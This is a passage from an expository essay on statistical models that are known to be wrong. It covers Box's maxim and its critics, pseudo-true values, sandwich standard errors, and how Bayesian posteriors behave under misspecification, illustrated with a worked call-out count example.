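Here β measures some feature of the errors, such as the heaviness of their tails, β₀ is the value the analyst assumes, and y is whatever the analyst cares about, such as the rate of false alarms. The harm done by a departure of β from β₀ depends on how sensitive y is to β as well as on the size of the departure, so a small departure can do more harm than a large one. Box added that the departure may not be visible in the data. For example, the errors can have tails heavy enough to ruin Bartlett's test even when a small sample shows no clear sign of them. He therefore advised people to allow in advance for departures that are likely, harmful and hard to detect, and to leave the rest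 to later checks.

### Three claims in one maxim

People use "all models are wrong" to make claims of very different strength. The mildest is that no simple model is exactly true. Box thought it would be remarkable if one exactly represented any real system. He also doubted that anyone with experience of real data believes a standard model holds for every observation, because accidents and unnoticed mistakes are so common. If one observation in twenty is bad, nearly two-thirds of sets of twenty will contain at least one bad observation.

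A stronger claim is that nobody could write down a true model, however complicated. Box suggested this when he denied that elaborating a model could make it correct. But his endless list of possible complications shows only that analysts can never be sure their model is complete, not that every model they could write down is false.

In 2015 the biostatistician Mark van der Laan called the stronger claim, that all models are wrong, "complete nonsense" in *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. *In Response to 'Statistics as a Science, Not an Art'* (Lavine, 2015) defended Box, as did Christopher Tong, and van der Laan replied to both. Van der Laan uses "model" to mean a set of distributions, and the set of all possible distributions of the data must contain the true one, if there is one.

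This is correct, but such a model may be too large to be informative. As the sample of a hundred zeros showed, nobody can give a useful confidence interval for a mean without excluding some distributions. Van der Laan accepts that analysts should narrow the set, but only with real knowledge that does not exclude the truth. The stronger claim is therefore plausible only for models restrictive enough to let people learn much from limited data.

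The most radical claim is that there is no true distribution for a model to match. Lavine's example is a large data set on the flow of carbon from the soil of the Harvard Forest into the air. The flow varies from place to place and over time, the boundaries of the study region are fuzzy, and nobody sampled the region at random. The investigators also want to understand what drives the flow beyond that region. Lavine concludes that the problem has no true model and no true quantity to estimate, however flexible the analysis. Tong has a similar doubt about many large data sets that did not come from designed experiments or surveys.

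Van der Laan replied that data have a probability distribution as long as they result from an experiment, including a natural one such as observing wildlife in a large area. This does not fully answer Lavine. A data set that arises only once is compatible with infinitely many distributions, including one that gives those data a probability of one. To single out the true distribution, someone has to specify what would count as repeating the experiment. Repeating it could mean observing wildlife on other days in the same forest, in other forests or in other climates, and the data don't determine which.

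If Lavine is right, there is no true distribution for a model of the forest to match, so the model can't be wrong in the way that a Poisson model of the call-outs is. It can still be more or less useful. Lavine finds a clear, nearly linear relationship between soil temperature and the logarithm of the flow, and he can ask where the relationship stops being linear and whether adding forest type or time of year improves the model.

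Box claimed less than Lavine. His formula for harm depends on the departures from assumptions that people meet in practice, so it presupposes that data have features a model can get wrong. His working rules require only the mildest claim and the warning that there is no natural point at which to stop elaborating a model.

### Objections to the maxim

According to the encyclopedia article *All models are wrong*, the British statistician David Cox argued in 1995 that saying all models are wrong is not very helpful, because the word "model" already implies simplification and idealization. In his view, nobody should expect a few formulas to describe a complex system exactly, and scientists build idealized representations because they capture important, stable features of such systems.

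Box would have agreed with almost all of this, as his discussion of the ideal gas law shows. But the reminder is useful because people can know that a model is an idealization and still rely on calculations that treat it as exact. Coen and his colleagues presumably did not believe that a linear equation described the stock market perfectly, yet they trusted significance levels that were valid only if the errors were independent.

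Another objection is that some models seem to be almost exactly right. Suppose the maintenance firm uses a good random number generator to choose 50 of its 1,000 buildings and counts how many have an old boiler. If K of the 1,000 buildings have one, the count has a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement from a finite group. This follows from how the firm chose the buildings, so a model that allows every K from 0 to 1,000 contains the truth. Similarly, if an experimenter randomly chooses ten of 20 plots of land to receive a treatment, all 184,756 possible choices are equally likely. If the treatment has no effect on any plot, the experimenter can calculate an exact significance level however strongly neighboring plots resemble each other.

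A defender of Box could reply that these models cover very little. They describe which buildings the firm selects or which plots receive the treatment. They do not predict how many boilers will fail next year or how well the treatment will work on another farm, and randomization cannot guarantee the assumptions that such predictions require. This is a better reply than pointing out that no physical device is perfectly random, since that error may be far too small to matter.

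Van der Laan mainly objects that people use the maxim to excuse models they know to be unrealistic. He compares this to designing a spacecraft on simplifying assumptions that would kill the astronauts. Tong replied that engineers use Newtonian mechanics, which relativity and quantum theory have shown to be wrong, to design the systems that keep a spacecraft from tumbling. Using modern physics would make the calculations intractable and bring no practical benefit.

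Van der Laan answered in the same exchange that Newtonian mechanics is extremely accurate for this purpose, and that biostatisticians hardly ever have a model that good. He uses linear regression to show how a wrong model can mislead. Textbooks teach that giving some observations more weight can make the estimated line more precise without changing which line is being estimated. This is true only if the real relationship is a straight line. For example, four points lie on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3 if all four points count equally, but about 2.3 if the first two count ten times as much as the others. An analyst who chooses the weights therefore also chooses which line to estimate, perhaps without realizing it.

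This is a good objection to careless uses of the maxim, but Box's second rule forbids them too. Someone who defends a model as useful has to say what it is useful for and show that its errors are small enough for that purpose. Tong can do this for the spacecraft. Richard Browne's comment on the exchange shows how easily usefulness can come to mean something else. In a lawsuit over racial discrimination in hiring, the plaintiffs' expert used simple regression and two-dimensional graphs, while the defendant's expert used a model with more than 50 parameters. The judge found for the plaintiffs and explained that he understood their expert but not the defendant's. The simple model was useful to the plaintiffs, but this does not show that it was accurate.

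### Parsimony against the elephant

Lindley gave nearly the opposite advice about model size. He followed Savage, who recommended making a model as big as an elephant, because he feared what a small model leaves out, as in the school league tables. Box's concern was that unnecessary parameters would waste data and hide whatever is simple and important.

Lindley did not consider overfitting a danger to a coherent Bayesian, who averages over all parameter values instead of choosing the ones that fit the sample best. The prior also limits how far an unusual observation can move the result.

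The counts example shows how well this can work. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate each building's underlying rate from one week's count. The parsimonious model gives every building the same rate, 4. A model with a separate rate for each building has as many parameters as observations, and its best fit sets each rate equal to that building's count. A building with no call-outs then has an estimated rate of zero, which implies that it will never have one. A Bayesian can use the same large model with a gamma prior that has mean 4 and variance 8, matching the real variation across buildings. The estimate for a building with k call-outs is (k + 2)/1.5, which is 1.3 for a building with none and 9.3 for a building with 12. The table gives the average squared error for these methods and for two other priors.

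| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One shared rate of 4 | 8.0 |
| Separate rates, best fit | 4.0 |
| Separate rates, prior with mean 4 and variance 8 | 2.7 |
| Separate rates, flat prior | 5.0 |
| Separate rates, gamma prior with mean 10 and variance 5 | 20.0 |

With the matching prior, the large model is the most accurate. Box's formula pσ²/n does not apply to it, because that formula is for least squares, which treats every parameter as completely unknown. But the last two rows show that coherence is not enough without a prior that resembles reality. An analyst who is confidently wrong about the rates can update consistently by Bayes' rule and still do much worse than someone who ignores the differences between buildings. Lindley could reply that an analyst who is unsure of the prior should treat its mean and variance as unknown too, and learn them from all the buildings. With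 many buildings, this would bring the error close to 2.7.

That reply works when the analyst knows which quantities to include, but Box's experience in industry had taught him that investigators often do not. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalls that when he joined the British chemical company ICI in 1948, its chemists laughed at his suggestion that they use designed experiments. They had already tried this, and thought it meant planning one huge experiment to cover every factor that might matter. Testing eight factors at three levels each, for example, would take 6,561 runs. After a few runs, they would find that they needed much higher temperatures and pressures, or had left out important factors, and would abandon the plan. They had tried to design the whole investigation when they knew least about it. Box imagines a statistician complaining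 that an investigator never mentioned the new factors at the start, and the investigator replying, "Oh yes, but I had not seen these results then."

In *Statistics for Discovery*, Box (2000) applies this to Bayesian inference. The posterior from one stage can serve as the prior for the next, but the model stays the same throughout, whereas discovery usually means learning how to change it. Box called scientific investigation "necessarily incoherent", meaning that nobody can predict the different paths that independent investigators will take on the same problem. Lindley's coherence is a requirement on one person's probabilities, and an investigator could satisfy it at every stage while following a path that nobody foresaw. Lindley also accepted that model building cannot be fully systematic, so he and Box disagree less here than their words suggest.

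Box was also willing to enlarge a model when he saw a reason to. In his analysis of Darwin's plants, he added a parameter for the shape of the error distribution and tried several priors for it, including one that favored shapes close to the normal. One of his examples from industry even supports Lindley. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF wanted to know whether a different casing would affect the life of a bearing, and planned about four runs with each type. Christer Hellstrand, a former student from Madison, persuaded them to also vary the heat treatment and how closely the balls touch the casing. No factor made a significant difference on its own, but increasing the two added factors together made the bearings last five times as long. A model limited to the casing could not have shown this, and the larger experiment needed only eight runs, about as many as the engineers had planned.

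## What an estimate converges to when the model is wrong

In the counts example, the Poisson model gives the right mean number of call-outs but badly underestimates how many buildings have none. Both results follow from maximum likelihood, which selects the member of a model with the highest likelihood. If the model contains the true process, the estimate normally converges to the true parameter value as the sample grows. A wrong model has no true parameter value, and a Stanford lecture raises the question of whether the estimate then means anything.

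### Why maximum likelihood finds the nearest member

Suppose that y₁, ..., y_n are independent observations from the true process p. Taking the logarithm of their likelihood turns a product into a sum, and neither this nor dividing by n changes which θ gives the highest value. Maximum likelihood therefore maximizes the average log likelihood,

(1/n) Σ log q_θ(y_i)

For any fixed θ, this is an average of n independent quantities, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expectation under the true process, Σ p(y) log q_θ(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits the expectation into two parts:

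Σ p(y) log q_θ(y) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q_θ(y)]

= constant − KL(p, q_θ)

Because the constant does not depend on θ, the value of θ with the highest likelihood in a large sample is close to θ*, the value with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. Econometricians call θ* the pseudo-true value, and it belongs to the nearest member of the model. The argument does not require p to be in the model. If p is in the model, the smallest divergence is zero and θ* is the true value.

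A full proof also requires that the average log likelihood approach its limit for all values of θ together, not just for each one separately, and that there be a single nearest member. If two members are equally near, the estimate can keep switching between them as data arrive.

For the Poisson model, log q_λ(k) = −λ + k log λ − log k!. Since the true mean of k is 4, the expected log probability is −λ + 4 log λ plus a constant, which is highest at λ = 4. It is lower by 0.15 per building at λ = 3 and by 0.11 at λ = 5. Over 100 buildings these differences add up to about 15 and 11, so the data will strongly favor a rate near 4 even though the true distribution is not Poisson.

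Reid (2025) traces the classical theory to David Cox in 1961 and 1962, Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982. Huber proved, without assuming that the model contains the true process, that the estimate converges and that its errors are approximately normal in large samples. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike connected maximum likelihood with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and used the connection to compare models. White brought these ideas together in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. He showed that the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may differ from the quantity a researcher cares about, and that the standard significance tests are invalid if the model is wrong. In a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi explains that the theory requires only convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

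### The sandwich variance

In a finite sample the estimate varies around θ*. To find out by how much, let s(y) be the derivative of log q_θ(y) with respect to θ, which statisticians call the score. Two averages under the true process, both taken at θ*, determine the variance:

A = −E[∂s(y)/∂θ]

B = E[s(y)²]

A measures how sharply the expected log likelihood curves at its peak, and B measures how much the score varies between observations. If θ has several components, A and B are matrices. A contains the negative second derivatives of the expected log likelihood, and B is the average of the product of the score vector and its transpose.

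At the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores of the observations add up to zero. Approximating the average score by a straight line near θ* gives

0 ≈ (average score at θ*) − A × (estimate − θ*)

so the error of the estimate is roughly the average score divided by A. The average score has expectation zero, because θ* is at the peak of the expected log likelihood, and its variance is B/n. Hence

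variance of the estimate ≈ A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n

People call this the sandwich variance because B lies between two copies of A⁻¹. The usual formula is A⁻¹/n, which is correct if A = B.

The two matrices agree when the model is well-specified because the probabilities in every member add up to one. Differentiating Σ q_θ(y) = 1 with respect to θ gives Σ q_θ(y) s(y) = 0, and differentiating again gives

Σ q_θ(y) [∂s(y)/∂θ + s(y)²] = 0

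This sum is an average under q_θ. If q_θ* is the true process, the sum is also an average under the truth, so −A + B = 0. If the model is wrong, the equation still holds for averages under q_θ*, but A and B are averages under p and can differ. White used the difference between them to test for misspecification.

In the Poisson model the score is k/λ − 1 and its derivative is −k/λ². At λ = 4 this gives A = 4/16 = 1/4 and B = 12/16 = 3/4. With 100 buildings, the usual variance is 4/100 = 0.04, for a standard error of 0.20. The sandwich variance is 4 × (3/4) × 4/100 = 0.12, for a standard error of 0.35. A direct calculation confirms the sandwich variance, since the estimate of λ is the sample mean, and the mean of 100 counts with variance 12 has variance 0.12.

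An analyst who trusts the Poisson model will report a 95 percent interval that extends 0.39 on either side of the estimate. That is 1.13 correct standard errors, so the interval contains the true mean about 74 percent of the time. More data do not improve this coverage, because the reported and correct standard errors shrink at the same rate. The geometric model also estimates the mean with the sample mean, but it implies a variance of 20, so its intervals are too wide.

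| | Truth | Poisson model | Geometric model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Probability of no call-outs | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| Probability of ten or more | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.107 |
| Standard error of the mean, 100 buildings | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the mean | 95% | 74% | 99% |

A and B are unknown in practice, but an analyst can estimate them by replacing the averages under p with sample averages. For the Poisson model, this means dividing the sample variance of the counts by n. The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer. The analyst draws 100 counts with replacement from the 100 on record, computes their mean, repeats this many times and measures how much the means vary. Drawing new counts from the fitted Poisson distribution instead would again give the wrong answer of 0.20.

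The sandwich standard error varies more from sample to sample than the one from the usual Poisson formula. With 100 buildings, the sandwich standard error is typically off by about 11 percent, while the Poisson one varies by 4 percent around the wrong value. With ten buildings, the sandwich standard error can easily be off by a third, and the resulting intervals will often be too narrow.

### Which quantities survive a wrong model

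The Poisson and geometric models both estimate the mean correctly because both are linear exponential families. These are models of the form

q_m(y) = exp[a(m) + b(y) + c(m) y]

where m is the mean. The score is a′(m) + c′(m) y. As shown above, its average under q_m is zero, so a′(m) = −c′(m) m, and the score simplifies to

c′(m) (y − m)

The average score under the true process is therefore zero when m equals the true mean, whatever the rest of the true distribution looks like. Normal distributions with a fixed variance are another family with this property.

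Christian Gourieroux, Alain Monfort and Alain Trognon showed in 1984 that the same holds in regression. Suppose the firm models the mean number of call-outs as a function of a building's age. If this function has the right form, its estimated coefficients converge to the correct values even though the counts are not Poisson. They also proved a converse, that estimates from any model outside the linear exponential families fail to converge to the correct mean for some true distributions. For instance, fitting a double exponential curve to the call-outs estimates their median, which is 3, rather than their mean.

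The guarantee covers only the mean of the data the analyst has. Suppose the firm's records list only buildings with at least one call-out, so the analyst fits a Poisson distribution with the zeros removed. The recorded counts have a mean of 4.5, which the model matches by setting λ to about 4.45. But λ is supposed to be the mean for all buildings, which is 4. For every 100 buildings on record, the model implies about one with no call-outs, when there are 12 or 13.

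Assuming the wrong variance can also make the estimate of a correctly modeled mean less precise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with error variances of 1 and 9. An analyst who assumes they are equally accurate will take the plain average, which has a variance of 2.5. Giving the better instrument nine times the weight reduces the variance to 0.9. *Sandwich regression for accurate and robust estimation* (Young and Shah, 2024) addresses this problem for grouped and repeated measurements. The method assumes only that the formula for the mean is correct. It chooses among a set of possible weightings by minimizing the sandwich variance, which does not rely on a correct model of the variances. In the paper's simulations and real data, this improved on standard methods.

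Estimates of other features of the distribution can converge to the wrong value, and the sandwich cannot correct this. With 100 buildings and an estimate of exactly 4, the sandwich gives a 95 percent interval for λ of about 3.3 to 4.7. The corresponding interval for the probability of no call-outs, e^(−λ), is 0.009 to 0.036, far below the true 0.111. The analyst would do better to ignore the model and use the observed proportion of buildings with no call-outs, which converges to 0.111 and has a standard error of about 0.03.

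### Fitting a straight line to a curve

In regression, even the formula for the mean is often wrong. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014; final version 2019) examines fitting a straight line by least squares to a relationship that may be curved. It defines the slope as that of the line with the smallest mean squared error in the whole population. This line exists whatever the shape of the true relationship, and the least-squares estimate converges to it.

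The slope of the best line depends on where the data lie. Suppose that y = x², with no random error. The best line has a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 5 if x is spread evenly between 2 and 3. Two studies of the same law can therefore seem to contradict each other, and it may be very hard to see why when there are many explanatory variables.

Curvature also makes the estimated slope vary from sample to sample, even with no noise in y, because each sample contains different values of x. For 100 values drawn at random between 0 and 1, the slope has a standard error of 0.032. The usual formula gives 0.026, and its nominal 95 percent intervals cover the slope of the best line only 88 percent of the time. The formula assumes that departures from the line are noise of equal size everywhere, but in this example they are largest at the ends of the range, where points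 have the most influence on the slope. The sandwich estimator corrects for this. Buja and colleagues point out that White showed this in 1980, although most people know the sandwich only as a remedy for unequal variances.

They compared the formulas on data about homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial property, the usual standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich standard error was 0.59. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error therefore fell from 2.8, which most researchers would consider significant, to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the usual one, 0.11 instead of 0.19. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) gives a similar result for regressions with many explanatory variables, where the usual intervals can cover too often or too rarely, depending on where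 the departures from the line are largest.

Sandwich standard errors are themselves very sensitive to extreme observations. When Buja and colleagues rescaled the Los Angeles variables to spread them evenly over a fixed range, the two kinds of standard error nearly agreed. Rescaling may be a better solution for some purposes, but it changes what the slopes mean.

### Freedman's objection and the reply

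The statistician David Freedman questioned the value of these corrections in a 2006 article, *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. He argued that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, and the sandwich hardly helps. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may give the right variance, but the parameter is probably meaningless, and he saw no reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

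The counts example only partly fits this dilemma. The Poisson model is wrong enough to make the usual standard error far too small, yet its parameter is the mean number of call-outs, which the firm needs for its budget. But Freedman's main concern was bias, and his objection is sound for the proportion of buildings with no call-outs. The sandwich gives the Poisson estimate of this proportion a standard error of 0.006, which correctly measures how much the estimate varies around the wrong value.

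Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter needs a useful interpretation but is not intrinsically wrong. On their view, a parameter describes the true distribution, and the model only serves to define the parameter. A least-squares slope, for example, is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of observations, with weights proportional to the squared distance between their x values. In the earlier example of four points on y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the slopes between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with weights 1, 4, 9, 1, 4 and 1. Their weighted average is 3, the least-squares slope. In the Los Angeles data, after adjustment for the other variables, tracts differ by an average of four to five homeless people for each percentage-point difference in vacant property.

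An average of this kind can still be uninformative. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y = x², the fitted slope is zero, although x determines y completely. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) accept that defining a quantity does not make it meaningful. They call a regression quantity well-specified if it does not depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed. The slope fitted to y = x² is not well-specified, because it changes with the distribution of x. If the relationship is a straight line, the slope is well-specified even when the errors are far from normal, so a model that wrongly assumes normal errors can still have a well-specified slope.

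This largely answers Freedman if the researcher wants to describe a population, but not if the goal is to extrapolate or predict the effect of an intervention. The line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 is right on average over that range, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.8 when the true value is 9. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) therefore recommends using such approximations to predict for whole populations, not at particular values of the explanatory variables.

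Randomized experiments are an important exception. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) addresses Freedman's challenge by examining which causal effects the coefficients of a wrong regression measure. Suppose that a treatment raises the outcome by 2 for half of the patients and by 6 for the rest, and that the outcome also depends on age in a complicated way. A researcher regresses the outcome on treatment and age, wrongly assuming a constant effect and a straight-line relationship with age. Because chance alone decided who was treated, treatment is unrelated to age in the population, and the coefficient on treatment still converges to the average effect, 4. Random assignment gives this parameter a clear meaning, so a correct standard error for it is useful.

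Andrew Gelman, by contrast, writes in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017) that he does not plan to use robust standard errors. He prefers to model unequal variances and clustering directly where they matter to his question, though he accepts that robust standard errors help researchers who do not want to do this. In the counts example, his approach might lead an analyst to the negative binomial family, which would give the right standard error and the right proportion of buildings with no call-outs. The sandwich can provide only the standard error, but the analyst does not have to guess the correct family to use it.

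### Intervals for the true parameter

How to interpret the parameters of wrong models is still unsettled. Shalizi's *Misspecification in Statistical Models* lists it among the things he wants to understand better. The question matters particularly to economists, because they often want to know a quantity that exists independently of the model, such as the average effect of a policy, and the pseudo-true value may be far from it.

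Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked when a Bayesian who knew the distribution of the data perfectly would treat the pseudo-true value as the true one. For models that impose more conditions than they have parameters, and so can be contradicted by the data, they found that the Bayesian must be almost certain beforehand that the model's errors are tiny and must consider much larger errors extremely improbable. But if the Bayesian gives even a small fixed probability to a wider range of errors, and the data contradict the model, the Bayesian's belief no longer concentrates on the pseudo-true value.

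They therefore constructed intervals for the true parameter that widen as the data contradict the model more strongly. For example, suppose three methods should all give the same policy effect, but with unlimited data they give 2, 4 and 6. If the methods have equal weight, the pseudo-true value is the average of the three results, 4. The 95 percent interval is the ordinary t interval for the mean of three observations, which runs from about −1 to 9. If the methods had given 3.8, 4 and 4.2, it would run from 3.5 to 4.5.

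A more common approach is to assume a limit on the total size of the errors and report every value compatible with it. Strangely, the reported range can be narrower when the methods disagree more, because their disagreement accounts for more of the permitted error. If the analyst assumes that the squared errors of the three methods add up to at most 9, the results 2, 4 and 6 allow true values within 0.6 of 4, while the results 3.8, 4 and 4.2 allow values within 1.7.

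The intervals that Andrews and colleagues propose need no limit on the size of the errors, but they require an assumption about the direction of the errors. In this example, the analyst must consider an error shared by all three methods no more likely than any other pattern of errors of the same total size. The 95 percent guarantee is an average over the situations the analyst considers possible, so it may not hold in each one. If all three methods rely on the same faulty survey, they may agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer, and the interval around it will then be very narrow.

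## What a posterior probability means when every hypothesis is false

Maximum likelihood selects one member of a model, whereas Bayes' rule gives every member a posterior probability. These probabilities add up to one whether or not any member is true, so when the model is wrong, a false hypothesis can end up with a probability close to one. Statisticians understand fairly well how this happens, but statisticians and philosophers disagree about what such a probability means.

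### How Bayes' rule sorts false hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses, q₁ and q₂, have equal prior probabilities. After n independent observations, the logarithm of the posterior odds is

log odds = Σ log [q₁(y_i) / q₂(y_i)]

By the same argument as for maximum likelihood, the average term in this sum approaches KL(p, q₂) − KL(p, q₁), whether or not either hypothesis is true. The log odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to n in favor of whichever hypothesis is closer to p, so the odds grow exponentially.

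In the counts example, suppose the analyst gives probability one half to the Poisson distribution with mean 4 and one half to the geometric distribution with mean 4. A building with k call-outs multiplies the odds on the geometric by

e⁴ × 0.2^(k+1) × k!

This factor is 10.9 for a building with no call-outs and 21 for a building with 12, but it is below 1 for counts from 2 to 7. The counts from about 60 percent of buildings therefore favor the Poisson, though never by a factor of more than 2.4. The rest favor the geometric, some by much larger factors.

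The Poisson distribution has a divergence of 0.40 from the truth and the geometric 0.05, so the log odds on the geometric rise by an average of 0.35 per building. After 20 buildings they average 7.0, which corresponds to odds of about 1,060 to 1. They vary widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 7.4, so anything from even odds to a million to one would be unremarkable. After 100 buildings the average is 35 and the standard deviation is 16.5, so the odds almost always favor the geometric.

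At odds of 1,060 to 1 over the Poisson, the geometric hypothesis has a posterior probability of 99.9 percent, even though it is false. If the analyst had also included the true distribution, the average log odds after 20 buildings would correspond to odds of less than 3 to 1 for the true distribution over the geometric. The geometric's high posterior probability means only that the Poisson is a much worse hypothesis.

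Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that he called the asymptotic carrier, which contains the members of the model nearest to the truth among those that the prior allows. Suppose the true mean is 4 and the prior in a Poisson model rules out all rates between 3 and 5. The posterior then concentrates at 5, which is slightly nearer to the truth than 3 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and more data will not move it to 4.

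Berk also showed that the carrier can contain several points, and that the posterior may then never settle into a fixed distribution over them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and shows that it does so for exponential families, which include the Poisson. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. In these models, the posterior concentrates at a rate that depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies close to the members nearest the truth.

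### The width of the posterior

A posterior centered in the right place can still be too narrow or too wide. If the model is well specified and the sample is large, the posterior is approximately normal by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, centered at the maximum likelihood estimate with variance A⁻¹/n, where A is the curvature of the expected log likelihood. The estimate itself has the same variance, so a 95 percent posterior interval contains the true parameter in about 95 percent of samples.

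Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior has the same shape, center and variance when the model is wrong. But the variance of the estimate is then the sandwich, A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, and the posterior variance does not change to match it. With 100 buildings and a flat prior on the Poisson rate, a 95 percent posterior interval is nearly the same as the uncorrected interval from maximum likelihood, so it too contains the nearest member only 74 percent of the time.

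Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an analyst who estimates the mean of a normal distribution and wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95 percent posterior interval contains the mean in 49 percent of samples, and if it is 10, in only 16 percent. If it is one half, the interval almost always contains the mean. Brunel (2026) proved versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*. These versions cover both right and wrong models, provided the log likelihood is concave in the parameter.

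### Dependent observations

These results mostly assume independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaced the divergence with a divergence rate, h(θ), which is the amount of divergence that each new observation adds in the long run. Under his conditions, the posterior density at θ shrinks roughly like

exp{−n [h(θ) − h_min]}

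where h_min is the lowest rate that the prior allows. Shalizi found the result through an analogy with natural selection. The hypotheses are competing types in a population, their posterior probabilities are their shares of it, and likelihood is fitness. Selection favors the fittest type present, however badly adapted it may be.

His example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in runs of even length. After a zero or a completed pair of ones, the process produces either a zero or a pair of ones, each with probability one half. Predicting the next digit requires knowing whether the current run of ones is odd or even, and the run can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the analyst considers every model in which the next digit depends on some fixed number of earlier digits. All of these models are false, because any fixed memory is too short for some runs. But models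 with longer memories fail less often, and their divergence rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. No model in the set is therefore nearest to the true process, and the posterior keeps moving toward models with longer memories.

Shalizi also proved that the squared distance between the Bayesian prediction for the next observation and the correct prediction eventually falls to h_min or below. The distance here is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In this example h_min is zero, so with a suitable prior the predictions become correct in the long run even though every hypothesis is false.

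The prior has to be suitable because some kinds of hypothesis can fit any sequence. For example, the hypothesis that the digits seen so far will repeat forever gives those digits a probability of one. It will almost certainly fail soon, but another hypothesis of the same kind will fit the longer sequence just as well. If such hypotheses have too much prior probability, they can dominate the posterior indefinitely. To exclude this, Shalizi needed conditions that involve both the prior and the true process, which the analyst does not know.

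### Equally wrong hypotheses

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, one might expect the posterior to stay near one half for each. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4. By symmetry, both have the same divergence from the truth, 0.144 per toss. The posterior odds on 3/4 after a series of tosses are

3^(heads − tails)

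After 100 tosses with 52 heads and 48 tails, the odds favor the hypothesis 3/4 over 1/4 by 3⁴ = 81 to 1, which gives 3/4 a posterior probability of 98.8 percent. With 48 heads, 1/4 has the same posterior probability. Only 49, 50 or 51 heads leave both hypotheses below 98 percent, and a fair coin gives one of these results 23.6 percent of the time. In the other 76.4 percent of cases, the analyst is more than 98 percent sure of a false hypothesis, and chance alone determines which one.

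Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, gives the name Berk's paradox to a similar case in which the hypotheses are 0.45 and 0.55. The average log odds are zero, but their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tosses. With hypotheses of 1/4 and 3/4, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 tosses, and a difference of 10 multiplies the odds by 59,049. More data therefore make the posterior more extreme without making it more informative. Giordano points out that a method that can always find the better of two hypotheses, however close they are, has to magnify small differences as data accumulate, so this behavior may be unavoidable in such a method.

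Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) toss a fair coin and compare two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.42 or 0.6. The posterior probability of 0.42, the nearer value, approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. But after 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still has a posterior probability above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of data sets, and this error occurs in more than 1 percent of data sets for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

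In the counts example, the posterior can also strongly favor the hypothesis that is further from the truth. Suppose the analyst considers only Poisson distributions with rates 3 and 5. Rate 5 is nearer to the truth, but only by 0.043 per building. With 100 buildings, rate 5 has a posterior probability above 99 percent in about 48 percent of samples, and rate 3 does in about 31 percent. The firm would need records from nearly 9,000 buildings to reduce that 31 percent to 1 percent.

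Yang and Zhu found that when two models are equally wrong, their posterior probabilities in large samples depend on whether the members nearest the truth are different distributions. If they are, one model gets nearly all the probability. If the two models approach the same distribution from different sides, the probabilities keep varying between data sets but do not always end up near 0 or 1. For example, suppose a balance has no bias, and an analyst asks whether its bias is positive or negative. One answer gets more than 99 percent of the probability in 2 percent of large data sets if the analyst knows the variance of the measurements, and in 44 percent if the analyst assumes a ninth of the true variance. But this overconfidence may do little harm, because the estimated bias will be close to zero whichever sign is favored.

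### Overconfidence about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses can give conflicting evolutionary trees probabilities near one. These trees show the order in which species diverged from common ancestors, and biologists infer them from DNA sequences. The analyses often give a single tree, or a group of species within it, a probability of almost 100 percent. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Biologists now commonly print a group's probability only when it is below 100 percent. Yet the preferred tree may change if researchers use a different model of how DNA evolves, include different species, or analyze proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

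Each hypothesis in these analyses combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. If the model of DNA change is wrong, every hypothesis is wrong, including the one with the correct tree. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species, with rates of change that varied across positions according to a gamma distribution, and then analyzed it with a model in which every position changes at the same rate. This is the same mistake as fitting a Poisson distribution with one shared rate to buildings whose rates vary.

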